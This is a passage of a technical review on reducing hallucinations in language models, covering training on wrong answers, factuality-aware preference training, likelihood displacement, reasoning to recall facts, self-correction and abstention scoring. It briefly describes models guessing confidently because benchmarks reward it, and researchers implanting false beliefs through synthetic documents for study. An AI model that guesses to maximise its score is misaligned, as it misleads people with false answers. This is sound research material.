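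For a single short question with a known answer, there is little reason to start by training on anything but the right answer. The case for training on wrong answers depends on whether it also improves answers to other questions and whether it helps with long responses that mix true and false statements.

### What a few hundred wrong answers teach

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the effect of wrong answers from that of right ones. They fine-tuned two versions of Mistral-7B, which they call heads, on school science questions from a multiple-choice test called ARC. One head learned the right answers and the other learned wrong ones, both with the usual next-token loss. To answer a new question $q$, the combined system picks the option $a$ with the highest value of

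$$\log \pi_{\text{right}}(a \mid q) - \log \pi_{\text{wrong}}(a \mid q).$$

An option therefore loses if the head trained on wrong answers finds it much more likely than the other head does.

Mistral-7B answered 60.0% of the test questions correctly before training and 66.3% after training on 6,615 right answers. Adding the second head, trained on as many wrong answers, raised accuracy to 81.2%. Most of the improvement came between 64 and 128 wrong answers, when only eight more parameter updates added nearly 15 percentage points. Each doubling of the right answers added less than one point on average. Results were similar when the untrained model replaced the head trained on right answers.

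Hamdan and Yuret compared three kinds of wrong answer. Near-misses were plausible wrong answers from the same question's options, such as "salt water" when the question was which substance is a compound and the right answer was table salt. The other two kinds were wrong answers to other science questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements", and text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano". Near-misses helped most, but even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%.

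The model very probably learned no new facts this way, because a few hundred wrong answers contain almost no information about what the test questions ask. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge it needed. Their measurements suggest that it became better at rejecting wrong options. Training on right answers made the right options more likely but hardly reduced the probability of the most tempting wrong ones. The other head learned to make wrong options more likely and right ones less likely, although it had never trained on a right answer.

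The second head could also have learned the style of the test's wrong options. That can't be the whole explanation, because wrong options from other ARC questions have the same style and helped less. All the results are for multiple-choice questions, though, and the two-headed system can't easily write text. The system might pick Oasis from a list of three bands without making the model any more likely to name Oasis when it isn't given the list.

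A related method does work for writing. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, fine-tuned a model on 10,000 false answers and used it only to adjust the original model's predictions. At each token, the system multiplies the original model's log-probabilities by a weight $\beta$ and subtracts those of the false model. With this method, Llama 2 7B scored the best option highest on 46.3% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 37.6%. Replacing the fine-tuned false model with a model prompted to fabricate brought almost no gain on this measure (37.9%).

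In short biographies, the share of correct facts rose less, from 63.8% to 66.3%. The false model for this test was trained on 3,500 invented biographies. The system has to run two models for every answer. To protect grammar, it considers only tokens to which the original model already assigns a fairly high probability, so it can't produce a name that the original model would almost never give.

### Preference training for factual accuracy

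Developers often make responses more helpful through preference training, which uses pairs of responses ranked by people or other models. These rankings can favor a confident false response over a plain true one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on ordinary pairs and found that five hallucinated more afterward. They counted a response as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini scored its accuracy below 5 out of 10. Qwen2 7B's hallucination rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8%.

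Their own method, F-DPO, first has GPT-4o-mini label every response as factual or not. If the preferred response is false and the rejected one is true, F-DPO swaps them. The researchers also had a model insert plausible errors into true responses to create more pairs of one true and one false response. For every such pair, F-DPO subtracts 100 from $m$, which keeps the push strong for much longer than in ordinary DPO.

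F-DPO reduced Qwen2 7B's hallucination rate to 8.2%. Six of the seven models hallucinated less after training, but Gemma 2 2B's rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so part of the gain could come from the models learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts, although its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample.

TruthfulQA is a better check because it has fixed answers and was not the source of the training pairs. Qwen2.5 14B ranked the best option first on 50.0% of the questions before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. Fine-tuning on factual responses alone lowered the score to 39.3%. This fits the ARC result, in which training on right answers alone did little to help the model reject plausible wrong ones.

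Long responses cause a further problem. If the preferred response contains eight true sentences and two false ones, DPO makes the two false sentences more probable as well. It also makes the true sentences in the rejected response less probable. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, solved this by counting only the sentences that push in the right direction:

$$m = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{true in } y^+} \log\frac{\pi(s_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i^+)} \;-\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{false in } y^-} \log\frac{\pi(s_j^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j^-)}.$$

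Here $\pi(s)$ is the probability of a sentence given the question and the sentences before it. Llama 3.1 8B wrote several responses to each of 8,046 questions, and the annotation model ANAH-v2 marked each sentence as true or false. For each question, the responses with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences formed a pair. The 177 test questions were about topics absent from training.

| Training | True sentences (ANAH-v2) | True facts (FActScore) |
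|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The gain on unseen topics is real but probably smaller than it appears in the first column, because ANAH-v2 also chose the training pairs. FActScore, a separate method, splits a response into single facts and checks each one against a reference source. By that measure, the number of true facts per response hardly changed (5.95 before Mask-DPO and 5.90 after) while the number of false ones fell from 21.3 to 18.6, so the model mainly learned to leave out false statements.

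The same effect was stronger for biographies, a task outside the training set. The share of true facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the average biography had fewer facts of both kinds. True facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2, and false facts from 31.6 to 15.2. Many readers would accept losing some true facts to remove more false ones, but the percentage alone doesn't show that trade. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) suggests a likely reason for the drop. Responses with fewer errors tend to be shorter, so a model trained with DPO can learn to write less. The paper therefore uses only pairs of responses of similar length.

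Covering more topics helped more than asking extra questions about the same topics. Gu and colleagues had 2,682 training topics with three questions each. When they used a third of the data, one question on every topic gave 69.0% true sentences, while three questions on a third of the topics gave 65.0%. They also split the topics by how similar the model's representations of them were to those of the test topics. Training on the more similar half gave 73.4% true sentences, compared with 68.9% for the less similar half. Training on new facts does the most damage to similar old facts, and here too training affected similar topics most, but it improved the answers.

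An earlier experiment found much less transfer. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two Llama models on about 2,700 pairs of biographies, using five preference methods. Nearly all the methods made Llama 3 8B more accurate at writing biographies. On other kinds of question, scores rose slightly or fell by as much as 8.47%. Training on only one kind of task may be why the models' wording on other topics changed so little. Adding pairs about single facts that a model judged correctly only some of the time raised scores by an average of 3.45%, both on biographies and elsewhere.

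### Who writes the preferred answer

Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred responses, to make them more accurate. After training on these pairs, the model scored 39.4%, down from 49.2% before training. Because the preferred and rejected responses came from different prompts, the model may have learned to imitate some difference between them other than accuracy. Training on pairs written by another model, InternLM2 7B, raised the score to 59.4%, while training on the model's own responses raised it to 77.5%.

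*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for training on responses that the model could plausibly write. If the original model gives a preferred response almost no probability, the DPO update for that pair shrinks towards zero. But pairs drawn only from the model's own responses can't correct an error that both responses contain.

This limits what preference training can do for a missing fact. If the model never answers "Oasis", none of its own samples can serve as the preferred answer, and the model may learn little from one the developer writes. The developer first has to use ordinary training on varied text. Once the model sometimes answers correctly, the developer can pair its own right and wrong answers for preference training.

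### Questions with one false detail

Errors that come from a shared habit are a better target. A clear example is the tendency of models that read images to accept false details in a question. Asked whether a picture of a cat by a door frame shows a cat and a pillar, such a model may say yes. In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that these errors become more common as the question gets more detailed. InternVL3.5 14B correctly answered "No" to about 80% of questions about a single object that was not in the picture, but to only about 20% of questions that combined several true details with one false one.

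For training, the researchers took long descriptions of pictures and had a language model change one detail, such as making a chrome bumper yellow. They wrote two questions, one with the true detail and one with the false one. For the false version, the preferred answer begins with "No" and gives the correct detail, while the rejected answer agrees with the mistake. For the true version, the preferred answer begins with "Yes". They trained four models with ordinary DPO on up to 160,000 of these examples.

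The tests are multiple-choice, and a model gets credit only if it answers both versions of a question correctly, so a model that always answers "No" scores zero. InternVL3.5 14B improved from 47.0% to 71.2% on questions about how several objects relate to each other. The largest gain was 25.4 points, for LLaVA-1.6 on questions about several attributes. Qwen2.5-VL improved by only one or two points on questions about several objects.

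The improvement carried over to eight hallucination tests that other groups had built. Three of the models did not get worse on any of them. LLaVA-1.6 lost about half a point on two tests and improved on the rest, gaining 19.3 points on HaloQuest, which contains questions with false premises. Average scores on six tests of general ability rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points, so the models had not simply become more reluctant to agree.

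The rejected answers were essential. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3.5 8B on the preferred answers alone, its score on questions about several objects fell from 74.2% to 37.5%. DPO, which also uses the rejected answers, raised the score from 74.2% to 76.5% with the same training questions. DPO with only the false versions of the questions also helped, but less than DPO with both versions.

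Transfer between question types was uneven. Training only on questions about several objects improved scores on all four types. Training only on questions about relations raised the score for relations by 17 points but lowered the score for several objects by 5.

These models could usually see the objects, so the training had to teach them to stop accepting false premises in questions, not supply new facts. A text-only model could make a similar mistake, for example by giving a year when someone asks when The Smiths played their first gig at the Boardwalk, although the band started elsewhere. Training pairs that correct the premise might help with many such questions if the model can recall where the bands really started, but results for images are only indirect evidence of that.

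### When the right answer loses probability too

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply after DPO, even on test prompts.

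Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. The models had to say whether they agreed with a statement, and DPO trained them to prefer one word to another. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs, measured when the preferred word's probability was lowest.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Where the probability went |
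|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly opposite answers, such as "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Partly to "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The fall in the last row is harmless because the meaning stays the same. The first one reverses the answer.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model represents each word as a single number, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2, and computes a word's score by multiplying that number by an internal state $h$. To raise the score for No relative to Never, training has to increase $h$. If $h$ increases by 1, the score for Never falls by 2 and the score for No falls by 1, but the score for Yes rises by 1. No and Never have such similar representations that lowering the score for one also lowers the score for the other.

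A real model represents words as long lists of numbers, but the same reasoning applies. If the model's representations of Oasis and The Smiths differ mainly in that Oasis is a 1990s band, training the model to prefer Oasis to The Smiths could also raise the probability of Blur, another 1990s band.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure the risk with a score that they calculate before training. Let $a$ be the sum of the model's internal states just before each token of the preferred answer, and $b$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

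$$\text{CHES} = \langle a, b \rangle - \lVert a \rVert^2,$$

and a higher value means that the preferred answer is more likely to lose probability. When they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented this, and worked better than adding an ordinary loss on the preferred answers.

This seems to conflict with the finding that near-misses make the best negative examples. But Hamdan and Yuret trained their two heads separately, so training against a wrong answer in one head could not make the right answer less likely in the other. Xiao and colleagues used near-identical questions, but the preferred and rejected answers began with opposite words. The danger is greatest when the answers themselves are similar, as with two sentences that differ only in the name of a Manchester band.

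Razin and colleagues tested agreement and refusals, not factual recall, so the size of the effect on the Boardwalk question is unknown. A developer can easily monitor it during preference training by tracking the probability of "Oasis" as well as the loss, and checking which other bands are becoming more probable.

### Text that says the claim is false

The developer could instead add a sentence such as "It is not true that The Smiths played its first gig at the Boardwalk." The next-token loss applies to every word, so training on this sentence also makes "the Boardwalk" more probable after "The Smiths played its first gig at". The words "It is not true that" affect this prediction only if the model has learned to use them when predicting later words, and a later question won't contain them.

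Some informal evidence suggests that this problem is real. A user of the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan, fine-tuned a model on false claims framed in different ways. Plainly stating that the document was false did little to stop the model from believing the claims. It believed them much less when the text attributed them to a known fiction author, or when a credible expert in the text said they were false. One user's experiments can't establish how often denials fail, or whether a denial can strengthen a falsehood that the model already believes, but they are a good reason not to rely on denials.

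Anyone who does use them needs to test more than the original question. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has deliberately taught models false claims by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. Its researchers then check whether a model uses the claim when reasoning about related matters and still repeats it when another model argues against it. They also compare the model's internal activity with its activity for facts it had already learned. The first two checks would work for the Boardwalk. For example, a tester could ask the model for a short history of The Smiths and see whether it mentions the club.

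A safer training example puts the false claim in the question. For the question "Did The Smiths play their first gig at the Boardwalk?", the target answer can be "No, Oasis did." Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the answer, so this example trains the model to name the right band without directly training it to write the false claim. The training set should also include similar questions whose correct answer is "Yes", or the model may learn to disagree regardless of the facts.

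## Adding examples when the model has the fact but fails to recall it

A model that wrongly answers "The Smiths" to a question about the Boardwalk may still complete a passage about it correctly with "Oasis". The model's parameters then hold the fact, but the model fails to recall it when asked the question. Training on the question with the answer "Oasis" will correct the model's answer, because each training step raises the probability of "Oasis" after that question. The model may be no better at recalling other facts.

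### Why restating one fact rarely helps with others

Even the strongest models often fail to recall facts they have stored, so restating facts one at a time is a slow way to correct the problem, especially since each fact needs examples in both directions.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether such restatements also help with facts that were not restated. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents containing two sets of facts about invented categories. For the first set only, they added statements that a model had derived with all of the documents in its prompt. These statements helped with some reversed questions about the first set, but on the second set the model did no better than one trained on the documents alone.

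As described earlier, training on MaybeKnown facts also improved recall of other MaybeKnown facts. But the training used thousands of examples built from the same few templates, so it is weak evidence that restating a single fact would do the same.

The alternative is to write examples that teach a way of answering. The facts in them matter less than the steps.

| What the example teaches | Prompt | Training target |
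|---|---|---|
| Recalling related facts first | The Boardwalk question | The Boardwalk was a club in Manchester. Famous Manchester bands include The Smiths, The Stone Roses and Oasis. Oasis played its first gig there. Answer: Oasis |
| Checking a first answer | The Boardwalk question | The Smiths. Wait, The Smiths started somewhere else. Oasis started at the Boardwalk. Answer: Oasis |
| Using the supplied text | A passage about the club, then the question | The band that the passage names |

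A developer would need examples like these for many different facts, and would then test the model on facts that none of them mention.

### How much thinking recovers

In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly known, but only 5–20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. The difference suggests that thinking mostly retrieves stored facts, but doesn't prove it, because a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to work out the answer.

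Thinking improved recall most where models did worst without it. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from the most-visited. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two. The strongest models still failed to recall 11–12% of all facts.

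Calderon and colleagues found that models built for thinking gave the right answer more consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. This is the opposite of what would be expected if thinking worked by making the answers more varied, so that one of them was more likely to be right by luck.

### What the extra text does

It is surprising that thinking helps, because a question about a band's first gig has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why it does in *Thinking to Recall*, using models that can answer with or without thinking. (The 2024 study on learning new facts is a different paper with the same first author.) They tested the models on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. Thinking helped no more on questions labeled as needing several steps than on simple ones, although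 few questions had that label.

The content of the reasoning may not matter, and the model may simply benefit from more computation, since each extra token gives it another pass through its layers before it answers. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
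|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row comes from another experiment in the same study, so the comparison is approximate. Some of the gain from the filler may come from switching the model into its thinking mode. But a single "Let me think." in that mode helped less than repeating the phrase, so the extra computation must matter too. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

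The other possibility is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list, again with thinking off. The model then named Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

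On both question sets, lists of facts worked much better than filler of the same length. The researchers removed a statement only if it linked the answer to the question, so a list could still mention the right name in another context. Part of the benefit may therefore come from narrowing the choice of names.

Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain from thinking to the facts in it. They base this on up to 100 attempts per question, counting a question as answered if any attempt was right. When the model gives only one answer, the table suggests that most of the gain comes from filler. The model may therefore not need the particular facts in hand-written reasoning examples.

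### Training a model to recall by reasoning

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) argue that reasoning models have learned to reason about mathematics and code, but not to reason in ways that help them recall facts stored in their parameters. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA by 1.1 points. It did not help with mathematics, presumably because the model already reasons about mathematics as well as it can.

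They then trained the model on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and learns from a score. The model answered each question eight times. An exact answer earned 1 point, a longer response containing the right answer earned 0.5, and a wrong answer earned nothing, with a small penalty for bad formatting. Training then made each attempt more or less probable according to

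$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j,$$

where $r_k$ is the score of attempt $k$ and $K$ is 8. Suppose that three attempts at the Boardwalk question earn 1 point for "Oasis" and five earn nothing. The average is 0.375, so $A_k$ is 0.625 for the right attempts and −0.375 for the wrong ones. Training makes everything in the right attempts more probable, including the reasoning, and nobody has to decide what good reasoning looks like.

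If all eight attempts fail, every $A_k$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This would happen about 6% of the time if the model answered "Oasis" with probability 0.30, and 92% of the time if the probability were 0.01. The method therefore suits facts that the model already recalls occasionally.

Ma and Hewitt compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's own reasoning, using only the cases where it reached the right answer. Of the two methods, fine-tuning is the one available to someone who can only add examples.

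| Test | Before | Fine-tuning on correct reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

The training questions all came from TriviaQA, so the gains in the other rows come from transfer. These gains are modest, and the one on SimpleQA is too small to distinguish from chance. A model of this size may lack most of the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Fine-tuning on correct reasoning achieved about a third of the gain on TriviaQA and a fifth on Natural Questions.

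It is unclear whether the model learned to reason better. Its reasoning grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and Ma and Hewitt often saw it state the right answer earlier instead of exploring further. They conclude that the right reasoning for recall is whatever leads the model to the fact, even if a person can't follow it. This is a reason to train on the model's own successful attempts rather than on reasoning that a person finds sensible.

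### Conclusions that the training text never states

Chaudhry and colleagues trained for a harder skill they call latent generalization, which is the ability to answer questions about what follows from the training text. If the text states that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, the model should be able to answer that dogs are warm-blooded. They replaced all such names with invented ones so that Gemini 2.5 Flash could not already know the answers.

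The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 7,140 documents about each of two sets of facts. They then had a stronger model, which was given the right answers, write example reasoning for ten questions about the first set, and discarded any reasoning that didn't reach those answers. After fine-tuning the model on the remaining examples, they trained it by reinforcement learning on 974 prompts about the first set, rewarding correct answers.

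For comparison, models trained on the documents alone or on the documents plus derived statements received the same kind of practice, without thinking. The thinking model did best on questions that required combining facts. On some of these, it nearly matched a model that had all the documents in its prompt. It also did about as well on the second set, where the derived statements had not helped.

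The second set had the same structure as the first, with new names and some changed properties. The experiment therefore shows transfer to new facts, but provides weaker evidence of transfer to new kinds of question. The thinking model also used far more computation for each answer.

Reversed questions remained difficult when the model could not reach the answer through other facts. On the first set, adding derived statements worked better than thinking, probably because some of those statements matched the test questions. On the second set, thinking worked better than adding derived statements but much worse than putting the documents in the prompt.

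Chaudhry and colleagues also used the invented celebrities from reversal-curse research. When the training text always gave the name before the description, the model with ordinary fine-tuning failed to produce a name from its description, even in 16 attempts. The thinking model sometimes succeeded by proposing names and checking them. Asked which free-diver swam with the Kraken, it recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and Tessa Montgomery was a hoverboard racer, rejected both, and continued through the other names.

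Each check goes from name to description, the direction the model has learned, so the model never has to reverse a fact. But it must first produce the right name, so the researchers also trained it to produce random names from the set. The model also made mistakes in checking, and its success rate on a single attempt stayed low.

The Boardwalk question should suit this method better. A model can easily include Oasis in a list of Manchester bands, and it may well answer correctly when asked where each band played its first gig. Training examples could show these two steps for many clubs.

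### Correcting an answer already given

A model can also state a wrong answer and fail to correct it, even though it would recognize the same mistake elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted errors such as "1 + 1 is 3" either into the user's message or into the model's own response, then let the model continue. He measured the difference as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share right after an error in its own response}}{\text{share right after the same error in the user's message}}.$$

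The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without built-in reasoning. Tsui attributes it to the models' training data, in which a typical response contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In one dataset written by a reasoning model, a typical response contains 170 such words.

He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. Over 98% of them were not about mathematics.

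| Test | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Right after an error in its own response, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 82.9% | 8.8% | 61.9% |
| School mathematics | 97.1% | 34.7% | 36.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 88.9% | 21.2% | 23.2% |

On average the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. In school mathematics, the original model's blind spot was 97.1%, which means it corrected at most 2.9% of its own errors, while the trained model corrected 36.3%. The smaller blind spot therefore can't be explained entirely by the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, which would also shrink the ratio. The improvement also shows that correction carried over to a subject the traces barely covered. Some of the gain may have come from the traces teaching the model to reason at length.

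After training, the model still reached a wrong answer in most of the mathematics problems, so the 76.0% does not mean that it corrected three quarters of its errors. Tsui had also inserted these errors, and models' own factual errors proved much harder to correct. When he presented such errors as the user's, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of 76 and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of 130, both without special training. A small model can't correct a false answer if it can't recall the true one, so correction traces alone would probably help little with most of these factual errors.

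Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without training. A developer could try this before writing examples. But every test response contained an error, so the experiment could not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Correction examples should also leave the wrong first answer out of the loss. In the table near the start of this section, the target for checking a first answer begins with the error "The Smiths". If the loss covers those words, training makes the error more probable. The model still learns to correct the error from the rest of the target.

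### Using what is already in the text

When the answer is in a document in the prompt, the model only has to find it, without adding anything. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this habit with an artificial exercise, a method they call SynTra. The model receives a list of random names and has to return, for example, the first five that begin with E. Any name that isn't on the list counts as a hallucination, so a simple program can check the answers.

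The researchers trained two 13-billion-parameter models, Orca and Vicuna, on this exercise and tested them on answering from search results, summarizing meetings and writing clinical reports. GPT-4 judged whether each response contained anything the source did not support, a narrower definition of hallucination than the one used elsewhere in this report. They trained either the whole model or only a set of numbers added to the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's prompt. In some runs, they also penalized changes in the model's responses to 50,000 ordinary prompts.

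| Training | Orca, average hallucination rate | Vicuna, average hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| Whole model, exercise only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| Whole model, with penalty | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| System message, exercise only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message, with penalty | 18.3% | 33.4% |

Training the whole model on the exercise alone worked well on the exercise but made both models worse on the real tasks. Jones and colleagues suspect the models learned accidental features of the exercise. The correct answers in the exercise never contain a line break, for example, and the trained models used fewer line breaks elsewhere. The penalty helped undo this.

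The best version reduced Orca's hallucination rate by 7.5 points, mostly through clinical reports, where the rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%. Those reports contained 19.2% fewer unsupported terms but only 1.4% fewer supported ones, so the improvement did not come from leaving out detail. Vicuna improved much less and lost 14.8% of its supported terms.

These models are old, but later work supports using the penalty, which has much the same form as the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2026 to protect known facts. Artificial exercises are easy to produce, so developers may be inclined to train on a great many of them. The results are a good reason to mix in ordinary prompts and to test the trained model on real documents before using it.

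### Longer and more convincing errors

Reasoning gives a model more chances to make things up. If it first wrongly states that The Smiths opened the Boardwalk, the wrong answer will follow, and a reader may find that answer more convincing because it comes with a reason.

Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact in its own reasoning separately. When all the facts were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 71.1% on EntityQuestions. When at least one was false, the figures were 26.4% and 32.2%.

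Much of this gap could arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared attempts with and without false facts at the same question, and fitted a line predicting the success rate of the first group from that of the second. The slope was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean no difference if the line passed through zero. They conclude that false facts in the reasoning make a wrong answer more likely. The effect is plausible, but the slope is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the success rates come from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the rates used for prediction flattens a fitted line even if false facts don't lower the success rate.

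Thinking still raised the share of right answers on both question sets, despite the false steps. This doesn't show whether thinking reduces hallucination, because a model can give more right answers and also give wrong answers where it used to abstain. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, got most SimpleQA questions wrong and almost never abstained. Calderon and colleagues describe the wider evidence as contested, with some studies finding that reasoning improves accuracy and others that it increases hallucination.

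A developer choosing reasoning examples needs to check the facts in each trace as well as the final answer, because about a quarter to a third of the traces with a false fact still ended in the right answer. Training on those would teach the false facts along with the reasoning method. In a simulation, selecting only traces whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A system with web search could look up the answer, so this check is most useful for preparing training data.

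The developer should also check that the model has the facts needed to answer the practice questions. Reasoning rarely produces a fact the model lacks, and example reasoning that reaches one anyway may teach the model to justify a guess with a plausible argument.

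## Training the model to say that it does not know

Developers cannot write training examples for every fact a model lacks, so there will always be some questions it cannot answer. On those questions, the model can only guess or say that it does not know. Models often guess, probably partly because of how developers grade them.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. The imaginary Boardwalk model, which correctly answers Oasis three times in ten, therefore averages 0.30 points when it answers and zero when it abstains. Guessing never scores lower than abstaining, and its expected score is higher if the guess has any chance of being right, even one in a thousand.

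OpenAI found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair response that contains a hallucination. When "I don't know" earns no credit, o4-mini narrowly beats gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, despite giving many more wrong answers.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from grading. Measuring this requires training the same model under different rewards, as in the two experiments described below.

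### A scoring rule with a threshold

OpenAI proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above the threshold.

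| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.30 | At p = 0.60 | At p = 0.80 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(OpenAI's paper prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

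*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies all of these scores by $1-t$, which leads to the same decisions. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper also warns that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows how likely it is to be right.

The Boardwalk model has this problem. It gives The Smiths a probability of 0.60. If it treats that as its chance of being right, it will answer The Smiths at a threshold of 0.5, for an expected gain of 0.20 points. Because the answer is wrong, it will lose a point every time. Abstention is therefore a poor remedy for a falsehood that the model has learned well. It suits questions where the model gives each of many possible answers a low probability, as with an unknown birthday.

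OpenAI wants test designers to state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. One model can then be the best at every threshold. If the threshold isn't stated, a model that rarely answers when unsure will score best when the hidden penalty for wrong answers is high, and a model that guesses more will score best when it is low.

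Stating the confidence threshold isn't enough to make current models follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer above 10% confidence. That would make sense only if its chance of being right was below 10% on nearly half the questions. In another study the paper cites, telling a model to abstain changed its behavior more than the size of the penalty did.

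### How developers make abstention examples

The usual method comes from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which had a model answer every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the right ones. In the main version, every training example kept the right answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaced the right answer to each question the model had got wrong. If damage to the model is a concern, the variant has the advantage of not teaching it any new facts.

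Sampling one answer is a noisy test, since the Boardwalk model would pass it three times in ten. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each question and changed the target to "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong. That rule relabels too few questions, since one that the model gets right only one time in 50 would almost certainly keep its original answer. It would be more consistent to pick a threshold first and, for example, relabel every question that the model gets right less than half the time.

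Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the model each question ten times and marking the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This generally worked better than their first method, but a model that gave the same wrong answer all ten times would still count as sure.

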